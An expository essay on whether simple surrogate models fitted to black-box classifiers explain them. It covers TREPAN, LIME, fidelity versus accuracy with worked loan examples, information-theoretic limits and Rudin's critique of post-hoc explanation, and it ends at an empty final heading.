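# Whether a simple model fitted to a black box reveals how the black box works

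## Black boxes, surrogate models and how one is fitted to the other

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simple, readable model trained to reproduce the predictions of another model that is too complicated or too secret to read. Researchers have extracted small decision trees from neural networks since at least the mid-1990s. Surrogates are now an established way of trying to explain credit scores, diagnoses and risk ratings, though researchers disagree about how much they explain.

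A predictive model is a function that takes a list of features describing a case, such as a loan applicant's income, debts and late payments, and returns a prediction. The prediction is either a class ("will default") or a score (a 0.7 probability of default). A learning algorithm usually finds the function by searching a large family of candidates for one whose predictions match the recorded outcomes of past cases.

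Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives two reasons why a model may be a black box. It may be too complicated for anyone to understand, as deep neural networks tend to be, or its owner may keep it secret. Some models are both. COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again, seems to be secret but not complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could follow if the company released it. An analyst at least knows which variables go into a complicated model that is open to inspection, but an outsider may be unable even to give a secret model an input and see its prediction, which leaves nothing to fit a surrogate to.

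There is less agreement on what makes a model interpretable. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that researchers recognise a small set of readable forms: decision trees, rules and linear models. Rudin's example is a rule list that an algorithm learned from Florida records. It predicts arrest within two years for males aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. These rules are the entire model, and a reader can apply them to a new person in seconds.

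A readable form alone doesn't make a model interpretable. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) proposes a stricter test: a person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A linear model with thousands of weights fails this test, and so does a very deep tree, although the path from the tree's root to one prediction may be short even when the whole tree is far too big to survey. An interpretable model therefore has to be small as well as readable in form, and anyone building a surrogate has to decide how small it should be.

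### Fitting a global surrogate

A global surrogate is meant to cover all the inputs the black box handles. To build one, an analyst can use the inputs from the black box's own training data or, as Politecnico di Torino's *XAI 04 posthoc global* (2024) also allows, a new dataset with a similar distribution. The analyst records the black box's prediction for each input, then chooses a simple model class, such as trees with at most three levels of tests. An ordinary learning algorithm fits a model of that class to the inputs and predictions. Finally, the analyst measures how often, or how closely, the two models agree, preferably on inputs not used in the fitting. *ReasonX* (2026) does the fitting in a few lines of Python that train a neural network, use it to label the data, and train a depth-three tree on those labels.

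A surrogate is fitted to the black box's predictions, not to the recorded outcomes. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) used a random forest as their black box, which combines the predictions of many decision trees (500 in their case). They then fitted two single trees in the same way, except that one had to match the forest's predictions and the other the recorded outcomes. Each leaf, or end point, had to hold at least a tenth of the training cases, so neither tree could have more than ten leaves. The first tree is a surrogate, and the second is a direct model.

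Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, put the general problem in one line. Writing $f$ for the black box and $g$ for a candidate from the simple class $\mathcal{G}$, the task is

$$\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(g, f) + \lambda R(g)$$

where $L$ measures disagreement with the black box, $R$ measures complexity (the number of leaves, for instance) and $\lambda$ sets the price of complexity. A high $\lambda$ gives a short model that misses more of the black box's behaviour. Most surrogates, as Vidal and Ferry note, have to agree with the black box only on a finite set of points, and that makes the choice of points matter a great deal.

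### Growing a tree by querying: TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree from a neural network and makes unusually good use of queries to the network. An ordinary tree-growing algorithm starts with all the training cases at the root, finds the test that best separates the classes, splits the cases by that test, and repeats the process on each branch. After several splits a branch may hold only a few cases, and a test chosen from so few is often a bad one.

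TREPAN avoids the shortage because the network can label any input, including an invented one. At each node, the algorithm generates random cases that satisfy every test on the path from the root and queries the network for their classes. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases, real and generated, before choosing each split. It draws each feature's value from that feature's own distribution in the training data, so a generated case can combine values that rarely occur together in reality.

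The order of growth is also different. TREPAN expands first the node where the tree stands to gain most agreement with the network, using the priority

$$\text{priority}(n) = \text{reach}(n) \times (1 - \text{fidelity}(n))$$

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at node $n$ and fidelity is the share of those on which tree and network currently agree. A node that receives 30% of inputs with 80% agreement scores 0.06. One that receives 5% with 50% agreement scores 0.025 and has to wait, although the tree is doing much worse there.

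Each split may be an "m-of-n" test, such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The algorithm finds the best single condition, then tries adding others one at a time. A node becomes a leaf once enough queries make it very probable that nearly all cases reaching it belong to one class. A size limit, 15 internal nodes in the experiments, keeps the tree readable. On unseen test cases, the finished trees matched the network's answer 95.9% of the time for congressional voting records, 94.1% for heart disease, 92.4% for protein-coding regions of DNA and 85.7% for promoters, another DNA task. The procedure does not use the network's internals, so it would work on other opaque models too.

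### Fitting around one case: LIME

A local surrogate covers only inputs near one case and is used for a narrower purpose, to explain why a particular person or document got a particular prediction. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method, LIME, for use with any black box.

Suppose the black box sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and someone wants to understand its verdict on one post. LIME describes the post by the presence or absence of each word. It makes thousands of altered copies by dropping words at random, queries the black box on each copy and records the probability that comes back. It then fits a linear model that predicts those probabilities from the words that remain, and it counts copies close to the original more heavily. Formally, for a post $x$, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

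$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy, $z'$ is its list of present and absent words, $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood. A copy at distance $\sigma$ gets a weight of about 0.37, and a copy at $2\sigma$ gets about 0.02. To keep the result readable, LIME gives a nonzero weight to at most $K$ words. It picks these words with the lasso, a regression method that pushes most weights to zero, and then sets their weights by least squares.

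The output is a short list of words with weights. For one post the words were "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The classifier had scored 94% on held-out posts, partly because of accidents in the data. For example, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

Ribeiro and colleagues state that a good fit around one case doesn't carry over to the whole model, since a feature that matters near that case may not matter elsewhere. The neighbourhood is also a choice. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) compared six methods that claim to explain a single prediction and found that they sample quite different regions around the same case. LIME and a rival method, KernelSHAP, gave conflicting explanations of one prediction by a random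 forest. A straight-line fit can also be poor however the neighbourhood is drawn. In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026), the local fit of linear LIME got worse as the neural network it was explaining grew more complex. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) sensibly recommends reporting how the neighbourhood was defined and the share of test cases on which the local fit is acceptable.

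### Fidelity and accuracy

Two measurements are easy to confuse. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate agrees with the black box. Accuracy is how closely a model agrees with what actually happened. For classes, both are simple shares over $n$ cases, with $y_i$ the recorded outcome of case $i$:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = f(x_i)\}}{n}, \qquad \text{accuracy of } g = \frac{\#\{i : g(x_i) = y_i\}}{n}$$

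For scores, the usual measure of fidelity is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's scores that the surrogate reproduces:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \bigl(g(x_i) - f(x_i)\bigr)^2}{\sum_i \bigl(f(x_i) - \bar f\bigr)^2}$$

where $\bar f$ is the black box's average score. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the surrogate does no better than giving every case that average.

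In an invented example, a black box gives each of ten loan applicants a probability of default and predicts default when it is above 0.5. The surrogate is a decision tree with one test, whether the applicant has two or more late payments. Each branch returns the average of the black box's probabilities for the applicants in it, which is 0.8 for those with two or more late payments and 0.2 for the rest.

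| Applicant | Late payments | Black box | Surrogate | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1, repay | 0.2, repay | repaid |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1, repay | 0.2, repay | repaid |
| 3 | 0 | 0.1, repay | 0.2, repay | repaid |
| 4 | 1 | 0.1, repay | 0.2, repay | repaid |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2, repay | 0.2, repay | defaulted |
| 6 | 1 | 0.6, default | 0.2, repay | defaulted |
| 7 | 2 | 0.7, default | 0.8, default | repaid |
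| 8 | 3 | 0.8, default | 0.8, default | defaulted |
| 9 | 3 | 0.8, default | 0.8, default | defaulted |
| 10 | 4 | 0.9, default | 0.8, default | defaulted |

The black box is wrong about applicants 5 and 7, so its accuracy is 80%. The surrogate disagrees with it only on applicant 6, so its fidelity is 90%. The surrogate repeats both of the black box's errors, which count as successes for fidelity, and adds one of its own, so its accuracy is 70%. If the one disagreement had been on applicant 5 instead, fidelity would still be 90%, but accuracy would be 90%, higher than the black box's own. Raising fidelity can therefore lower accuracy.

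The scores show a wider gap. The squared differences between surrogate and black box add up to 0.22, with 0.16 coming from applicant 6 alone. The squared differences between the black box's scores and their mean of 0.44 add up to 1.084, so $R^2 = 1 - 0.22/1.084$, or about 0.80. When the surrogate is compared with the outcomes instead, with 1 for default and 0 for repayment, its $R^2$ drops to 0.12.

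These figures describe only these ten applicants. Fidelity and accuracy always depend on the evaluation distribution, meaning the inputs used to measure them and how often each occurs. If applicants like number 6 were common, the same tree would have much lower fidelity.

### Three things a reader may want to know

The surrogate tree's single test, whether an applicant has two or more late payments, is a fair summary of what the black box predicts. The black box predicts default for everyone with two or more late payments and repayment for everyone else except applicant 6. Fidelity measures this agreement between the tree's predictions and the black box's.

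The same reader might hope to learn the black box's mechanism, which is how it computes its predictions. It might count late payments, or it might not receive them as input at all and rely on the ratio of debt to income, which happens to rise with late payments in these ten people. The table would look the same in either case.

Or the reader might want to know whether borrowers with late payments actually default more often. Among these ten, three of the four with two or more late payments defaulted, compared with two of the other six. But those counts come from the outcome column, which was not used to fit the surrogate, and they don't show whether late payments help cause default.

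Several authors draw parts of this distinction. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts a loan applicant, who wants to know why a particular model made its prediction, with a biologist, who wants to know the causal relationship underlying the data. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) draws the same contrast and adds that an explanation can be right about a model even when the model relies on spurious correlations. Lipton instead distinguishes understanding how a model works from getting other useful information out of it, and acknowledges that an account of a model's predictions may not reveal its mechanism.

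Even Rudin, who objects that surrogates can misrepresent the black box's computation, is willing to call them "summaries of predictions". The dispute is over whether a surrogate can also show how the black box computes its predictions or what is true of the world.

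## What a surrogate adds to the predictions it was fitted to

Information theory seems to settle part of this dispute. An analyst with only query access learns about a black box from its predictions and, as *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (2020) points out, from essentially nothing else. The fitting algorithm turns those predictions into a surrogate, using a model class the analyst picked and perhaps some random numbers. The model class and the random numbers carry no information about this particular black box, so the surrogate can't contain anything about it that wasn't already in the predictions.

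To put this formally, let $F$ be the unknown black box, $D$ the record of queries and predictions, and $G$ the surrogate. Because $G$ depends on $F$ only through $D$, the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(F;G) \le I(F;D)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Fitting can't create information, but it can lose it, and a short surrogate usually loses a lot. If an analyst chooses a points system because the vendor's brochure mentions one, that outside information belongs in $D$ too, and the inequality still holds.

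*The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) derives a minimum number of queries from the same kind of reasoning. It treats methods like LIME as communication over a noisy channel, where each query conveys a limited number of bits. Identifying which $k$ of $d$ features matter takes $\log_2\binom{d}{k}$ bits, and if the queries together supply fewer, no method can identify the features reliably. In one simulation, two of 12 features mattered, so identifying the right pair among 66 took about 6 bits. An exhaustive search over pairs began to succeed close to the theoretical minimum number of queries, while the lasso, which LIME uses, needed more. In another test, the black box summed the brightness of an astronaut's face in a photograph. With 800 queries, the explanation located the face when the photograph was divided into about 60 patches, but not when each of roughly 10,000 pixels was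 a separate feature.

### A table that nobody can read

People can learn something from a surrogate because they don't already know everything that follows from the predictions they have collected.

Suppose a black box takes 20 yes/no inputs and returns the majority answer of inputs 4, 9 and 17. An analyst queries every combination and records the answers in a table of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, rows. A decision tree with six leaves gives the same answers. It tests input 4, then input 9, and then input 17 only if the first two disagree. Anyone could compute either one from the other, so the table and the tree contain the same information.

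Looking up a single case is easy in either the tree or the table. The tree also makes it easy to check whether input 12 ever makes a difference. Input 12 doesn't appear in the tree, so the answer is no. Getting the same answer from the table requires comparing 524,288 pairs of rows that differ only in input 12. The tree contains no information that is missing from the table, but it is the only one of the two that a person can read.

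Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a definition of information that captures the difference. Their example is an encrypted message. In Shannon's sense, it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. To a real reader it is useless. They therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use, and measure how much a clue $X$ improves the best prediction of $Y$ within that family:

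$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f[x](y)\bigr]$$

The usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$, where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest expected log loss that a family of predictors $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve on $Y$ given $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest it can achieve without $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is restricted, processing $X$ can increase its usable information. For example, decrypting a message raises it from about zero. If $\mathcal{V}$ is whatever a person can work out in a few minutes, a million-row table of the black box's predictions has almost no usable information about which inputs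 matter, while the tree fitted to the table has all of that information.

Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more aptly describes processing as making existing information more usable without creating new information. The inequality, a theorem about readers with unlimited computing power, remains true. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) develops a related measure of what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data.

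The majority example is favourable because the function is simple. If coin flips had filled in the table, no short tree would match it. The proof in *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) implies that for nearly all such random tables, any description shorter than about 18% of the table's length is wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. (Rao states the result for descriptions almost as long as the table, but the counting in the proof doesn't support it for descriptions that long.) A surrogate can make the predictions more usable only if they have regularities that its model class can express.

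### Inputs that nobody has queried

Analysts rarely have the complete table. Suppose an analyst makes 1,000 random queries, less than 0.1% of the possible inputs, and fits the six-leaf tree to the results. The tree also predicts the output for each of the million or so other rows. The queries alone don't support any of those predictions, because each unqueried row could be "yes" or "no" and the table would still fit the queries.

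A prediction about an unqueried input relies on the assumption that the black box behaves like some member of the chosen model class. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, similarly describes TREPAN as inductive learning in which the network supplies the examples. Such predictions are often right, and the analyst can test them with fresh queries. If the surrogate agrees with the black box on all 1,000 new random inputs, the analyst can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than about 0.3% of inputs drawn in the same way.

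Now change the black box so that it reverses its answer whenever 12 of the other 17 inputs show one particular pattern. Random inputs show the pattern once in 4,096 cases. The six-leaf tree is wrong on all of those and right on everything else, so its fidelity is 99.98%. The chance that 1,000 random queries meet the pattern at least once is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4096}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.22$$

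About 78% of the time, the analyst sees perfect agreement and has no reason to suspect an exception. The analyst would need about 12,300 queries for a 95% chance of encountering the pattern. Even an analyst who encounters it will probably see only one odd case in a thousand, and a fitting algorithm that penalizes complexity will ignore it. An exact tree that checks for the pattern first needs 78 leaves instead of six. A rule list would need only four extra rules, so whether the exception is worth including depends partly on the model class.

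The 99.98% is also calculated as if every combination of inputs were equally common. Suppose the inputs describe loan applicants, and at one bank 10% of applicants fit the pattern. With the same tree and the same black box, fidelity at that bank is only 90%, and it is zero among the applicants who fit the pattern.

### Scoring a surrogate against a trivial predictor

A high fidelity figure can be nearly worthless even on the right distribution. If a black box flags 1% of payments as fraud, a surrogate that never predicts fraud has 99% fidelity. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, proposes to score surrogates against an explicit reference predictor, as weather forecasters do. If $D_\mu(g,f)$ is the average squared difference between surrogate and black box over the evaluation distribution $\mu$, and $r$ is the reference, then

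$$\text{TMS}_\mu(g;r) = 1 - \frac{D_\mu(g,f)}{D_\mu(r,f)}$$

This is $R^2$ with the reference in place of the black box's average prediction, so 0 means the surrogate does no better than the reference, and a negative score means it does worse. Unlike ordinary $R^2$, the proposal requires the analyst to name the reference and the distribution, and allows a more demanding reference than a constant.

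Burger trained a neural network on 2,000 points in two interlocking crescents, a standard toy problem, and picked 50 locations where the network was almost undecided. Around each location, he fitted a logistic regression to 3,000 random points and tested it on 4,500 others. He compared each regression with a constant baseline, the network's average prediction on the fitting points.

| Distance from the case | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Target-model skill |
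|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogate's fairly good overall score of 0.74 comes mostly from points far from the case it is supposed to explain. Close to the case, it predicts only a little better than a constant would. At the case itself, its probability was off by 0.19 on average.

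A skill score still depends on the evaluation distribution. Measured against a constant prediction of 0.5, the six-leaf tree scores 0.999 over all inputs to the altered majority box. On the inputs that show the pattern it scores −3, far worse than the constant, but only someone who already knew about the pattern would think to calculate that score.

The sampling can also put weight on inputs that could never occur. Burger generated variations on census records by adding random noise to five numerical features, including capital gains and losses. About 73% of the variations were physically impossible, mostly because a gain or loss came out negative. Preserving the correlations between features didn't help, but resampling from similar real records produced no impossible cases. A surrogate fitted to the noisy variations would use much of its limited complexity to match the black box's predictions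 for impossible records.

In a third experiment, Burger used one black box throughout, a random forest trained on six census features, and changed only how LIME's fitting procedure got its samples. Across 250 cases, shuffling feature values among similar records changed the top-ranked feature in 16% to 20% of explanations, compared with 8% for drawing a second sample from the same records. Yet the squared disagreement on held-out cases stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. LIME's own sampler changed the top feature in 90% of cases, but it also raised the disagreement to 0.017.

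Surrogates that fit about equally well can differ in which features they show as important. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats this as an identifiability problem, meaning that the observations don't single out one explanation. Explanations that agree on every observed input may differ on other inputs, so choosing between them depends on assumptions that researchers rarely check. The paper recommends applying the same method to a network with randomised weights. If the method finds an equally convincing explanation there, the original finding is not evidence of anything the network learned. This comparison is stricter than Burger's constant because it tests the explanation as well as the predictions.

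### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A surrogate with poor fidelity can be made more complex or restricted to fewer inputs. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat coverage as a third quantity to trade against fidelity and complexity. In their toy examples, a smaller region of inputs allowed a tree of the same size to match the black box better, or a smaller tree to match it equally well. But almost any surrogate will fit a small enough region, and a surrogate that covers so little isn't much use.

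Coverage also changes what the surrogate appears to show. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted logistic regressions to a neural network inside circles of different sizes around one case. The first feature had a positive coefficient in the largest circle and a negative one in the smaller circles. Whether that feature appears to raise or lower the prediction therefore depends on the circle, and both answers can be fair summaries of their regions.

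Rao's analysis illustrates how quickly a surrogate can grow with the number of inputs. Suppose each input to a black box lies between 0 and 1, and the output never changes faster than the inputs do. One way to approximate the black box is to divide the input space into equal cells and predict a constant in each. Keeping the error below 0.1 everywhere with this method takes 64 cells for two inputs and about a trillion for ten. Halving the width of the region along each of the ten inputs cuts the number of cells by a factor of 1,024, to about a billion. These figures are for one crude method that has to work for every such function, and a particular black box may be far simpler. But they suggest why it is hard to fit a global surrogate to a black box with many inputs, and why a local surrogate can be much simpler.

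Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a related result for systems such as language models. If the correct outputs are complex even given the inputs, no short explanation can completely capture the behaviour of a system that predicts them well. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. They advise explaining only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application, or accepting an imperfect surrogate. That seems right to me only if someone can say in advance which parts matter, and nobody would do so for the altered majority box.

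### A surrogate as a scientific theory

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) takes a different approach to error by requiring the surrogate to reproduce every recorded prediction of the black box. The surrogate's maintainers must revise it whenever a new prediction conflicts with it, and they must document how it works. The approach follows constructive empiricism, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that science aims at theories that are correct about what people can observe, whether or not the unobservable things in them exist. The paper therefore makes no claims beyond the recorded predictions, and doesn't claim that the black box follows the surrogate's rules.

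Müller and colleagues tested this by building a surrogate for a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. For each animal, LIME selects at most three influential features. The algorithm looks for a "box", a set of value ranges on those features with a class attached. If the animal falls in a box with the right class, nothing changes. Otherwise the algorithm stretches an existing box, creates a new one, or dissolves the box that gave the wrong class. After 4,177 observations and 187 revisions, the surrogate had 20 boxes and matched the network on every recorded case.

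The twenty boxes are impressively few, but they are only part of the surrogate. To find the right box for a new animal, the user has to run LIME, which queries the network on 5,000 altered copies of that animal's measurements. Part of the prediction therefore happens outside the rules a person can read.

The perfect fit is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a file that stored all 4,177 predictions would fit perfectly too. Only the separate requirement that the surrogate be useful and readable rules out such a file. The revision record is more informative because each observation tested the surrogate when it arrived, and about 95.5% fitted without a revision. Müller and colleagues treat this figure as an optional diagnostic, but it is the best evidence they give about how the surrogate will do on the next animal.

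Müller and colleagues use a weaker standard than van Fraassen's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* explains that an empirically adequate theory must fit all actual observable phenomena, including those that nobody ever observes. For a black box, that would cover at least every prediction it makes in use, logged or not. Müller and colleagues require agreement only with the observations available so far, so the six-leaf tree counts as an adequate theory of the altered majority box whenever the first 1,000 queries happen to miss the pattern.

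Manifestationalism is the view that science aims only to fit what people actually observe. In *A Modest Defense of Manifestationalism*, Asay and Bordner discuss the standard objection to it, from Gideon Rosen. An archaeologist has a theory that fits every Etruscan urn found so far, and can either dig up the last unexplored site or destroy it. If the aim is only to fit observed urns, destroying the site is the safe choice. Asay and Bordner think the objection fails, but the view they defend covers everything that anyone will ever observe, which is more than a log of past queries.

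Rosen's worry applies to auditing. A company whose surrogate fits every logged prediction can't improve that fit with another query, and might worsen it. Müller and colleagues require a revision when a conflicting observation arrives, and ordinary use of the black box will produce some. But their framework doesn't require anyone to look for conflicts. An auditor could fix this by scheduling new queries, chosen by someone with no stake in the result, and reporting how often the surrogate failed before each revision.

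Their silence about hidden rules is easier to defend, at least for outsiders. As they note, several surrogates can match a black box perfectly while using different internal logic, and adding LIME's feature weights to the evidence rules out some surrogates but doesn't show which logic the black box uses. But van Fraassen's caution concerns things like electrons, which nobody can observe unaided. A black box's mechanism is often inaccessible only because the owner keeps it secret, and the owner's engineers can open the model, change parts of it and see what happens.

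## Whether an approximation must be wrong, and whether that matters

Rudin argues that a surrogate for a model people still need is certain to be wrong somewhere, and that this makes it untrustworthy. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to what the black box computes would equal the black box.
2. People could then use the explanation and would no longer need the black box.
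3. So if people do still need the black box, any explanation of it is wrong for some inputs.
4. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and people can't trust explanations if a tenth of them are wrong.
5. If people can't trust the explanation, they can't trust the black box either.

Even if the first three steps are right, they show only that surrogates contain errors. Whether the errors matter depends on the last two.

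### Equal predictions from a different kind of model

An explanation might "equal" the black box by giving the same prediction for every input, or by reaching its predictions through the same steps. The six-leaf tree gives the same answers as the original majority black box, but that black box could be a neural network with thousands of weights that reaches them through different steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a similar dispute over the word "faithful". On one view, an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it, while on another it is faithful if removing what it picks out lowers the model's score.

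Rudin's argument requires only that the predictions be equal. A tree that always makes the same predictions as the black box could replace it, however each works internally.

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) produces exact copies of this kind. It converts small neural networks into lists of rules that make the same prediction as the network on every possible input. The algorithm uses the network's weights rather than its predictions, so the result isn't a surrogate in the usual sense, but it is as faithful as Rudin's first step requires. The inputs have to be categories, such as colour or marital status. Each hidden neuron adds up weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The algorithm finds the combinations of categories that make each first-layer neuron positive, then combines these rules layer by layer until it has every combination for which the network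 predicts "yes".

Their example is a network that predicts whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and its size (small, medium or big). Let $r$ be 1 for a red tomato and 0 for a yellow one, and let $s$ be 1 for a medium or big tomato and 0 for a small one. After some simplification, the two hidden neurons compute

$$n_1 = \max(0,\; 3r + s - 3), \qquad n_2 = \max(0,\; r + s - 1)$$

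and the network predicts "ripe" when $n_1 + n_2 \ge 1$. A big red tomato makes both neurons equal to 1, so the network predicts "ripe". A small red tomato makes both zero, and so does any yellow one. The network therefore gives the same answers as the rule "ripe if red and not small", although it adds up weighted sums and the rule checks two conditions.

Rudin answers that in such cases the original model was interpretable after all, and people need only the explanation. This is plainly right for the tomatoes, and nobody would keep the network.

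An exact list of rules is less helpful for larger problems. Lal and Mithal also trained a network to predict from nine features in 1994 census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The network has only nine hidden neurons, but the exact list has 12,802 rules for predicting a high income. Memorising every distinct high earner in the training data would take only 1,793 rules. When they kept only the 553 rules that apply to at least one person in the training data, the list still agreed with the network on 99.2% of test cases. So even for this small network, the exact explanation is too long to read, and any shorter one leaves something out.

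But an approximation can leave something out without being wrong. Each of the 553 rules is correct, because the network predicts a high income for everyone who satisfies it. The list disagrees with the network only because the comparison counts everyone who satisfies none of the rules as a predicted low earner. Someone who read the list as some of the conditions that lead to a high-income prediction would make no mistakes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* points out that an explanation's form doesn't settle what it claims, so people have to work that out from its purpose and use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* builds this into its definition of a surrogate, which starts from a chosen set of questions about the system and measures error only on the answers to those questions. So the six-leaf tree could be exactly right about whether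 input 12 matters and wrong about something else.

The second step also depends on who wants the explanation. Suppose a journalist extracted an exact, readable copy of a bank's credit-scoring model. The bank could keep using its own model, and the copy would still be an accurate and useful explanation of its decisions. An exact copy makes the black box unnecessary only for an organisation that can choose which of the two to use.

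### Explanations that are wrong a tenth of the time

People can often tell which explanations are wrong, contrary to the assumption behind the 90% argument. An explanation of a single decision starts from a prediction the black box has already made, so anyone who has that prediction can compare it with the surrogate's. In the earlier example of ten loan applicants, the one-test tree had 90% fidelity and disagreed with the black box only about applicant 6. A bank that used the tree to explain its decisions would notice the mismatch and could look for a different explanation for that applicant.

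For the other nine applicants, the check shows only that the two predictions match. It doesn't show that the black box would have predicted repayment for applicant 8 if she had had fewer late payments, or that it uses late payments at all. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes that researchers widely assume, though they rarely discuss it, that an explanation should add information about the function beyond the prediction itself. By that standard, the match for applicant 8 adds nothing, since she already knows her prediction. Anything the tree adds is about other inputs, and the bank would have to query the black box on those too.

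The check also requires access to the black box's predictions. If a doctor memorises a short rule list as a stand-in for a hospital's risk model and applies it at the bedside without running the model, she won't know for which patients the two disagree. Rudin's objection is serious in this case.

Errors in the approximation are more serious if they fall where people most need an explanation. Lal and Mithal tested for this with a simplified version of TREPAN, which fitted a tree to the network's predictions on its training data without generating new cases. They measured fidelity on all test cases and then only on those the network got wrong.

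| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's fidelity on all test cases | Tree's fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.4% | 94.9% | 85.5% |
| Contraceptive use | 64.7% | 93.6% | 90.4% |
| Nursery admission | 98.8% | 98.4% | 87.5% |
| Car ratings | 96.2% | 95.1% | 38.5% |

Fidelity was lower on the network's errors in all four tasks. The drop was very large for cars, although the network probably made only about 13 errors there, judging by the percentages. An engineer would learn little about why the network misjudged those cars from a tree that usually failed to reproduce the mistakes.

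The same numbers suggest that disagreements could help identify cases worth checking again. Each task has only two classes, so when the network is wrong and the tree disagrees with it, the tree must be right. In the income task, the network was wrong on 14.6% of all test cases, but on roughly 40% of the cases where the tree disagreed with it. This supports a modest version of Rudin's last step, in which a mismatch lowers trust in one particular prediction.

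A surrogate's errors aren't a reason to distrust the black box as a whole. People can measure a black box's accuracy against recorded outcomes without any surrogate. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that information about a system's reliability can help users justify accepting or overriding its outputs. A perfect surrogate wouldn't make a black box trustworthy either. The abalone surrogate that Müller and colleagues built matched its neural network on every recorded case, but the network itself was right on only 64% of validation cases.

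### The charge of rationalisation

Even when a surrogate agrees with a black box on a case, a critic can object that the surrogate merely rationalises the prediction, as a person might defend a decision with a respectable reason that had nothing to do with it. Babic and colleagues made this charge in 2021 against explanation methods in health care. They argued that the methods produce rationales after the fact, which may have no causal connection to the predictions, and called the result "ersatz understanding".

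Hatherley and colleagues reply that critics are holding machines to a higher standard than people. Human experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgments, and others rely on those explanations anyway. This is true, but it doesn't show that such rationalisations are harmless. In their own example, a manager rejects a technical improvement and blames the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own role. Lack of money may be a good justification, but an employee who finds the money still won't get the improvement approved, because the decision never depended on the budget.

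The comparison with human reasons may be misleading. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) argues that explaining a decision by reasons assumes a decision-maker with recognisable concerns and beliefs, which black boxes don't have. It concludes that causal explanations are a better model for what explainable AI methods produce. On that view, the objection to a surrogate is that its explanation includes features that did not cause the prediction.

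The charge that a simple model gives misleading reasons is partly testable. Suppose a decision tree fitted to a bank's black box attributes an applicant's rejection to late payments. The bank can set late payments to zero, keep everything else the same and run the black box again. If it still predicts default, the tree's explanation was misleading, because the applicant would have been rejected even without the late payments. If the prediction changes, late payments made a difference, at least for this applicant and this change. The test would still not show how the black box got from late payments to its prediction.

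### Surrogates as idealised models

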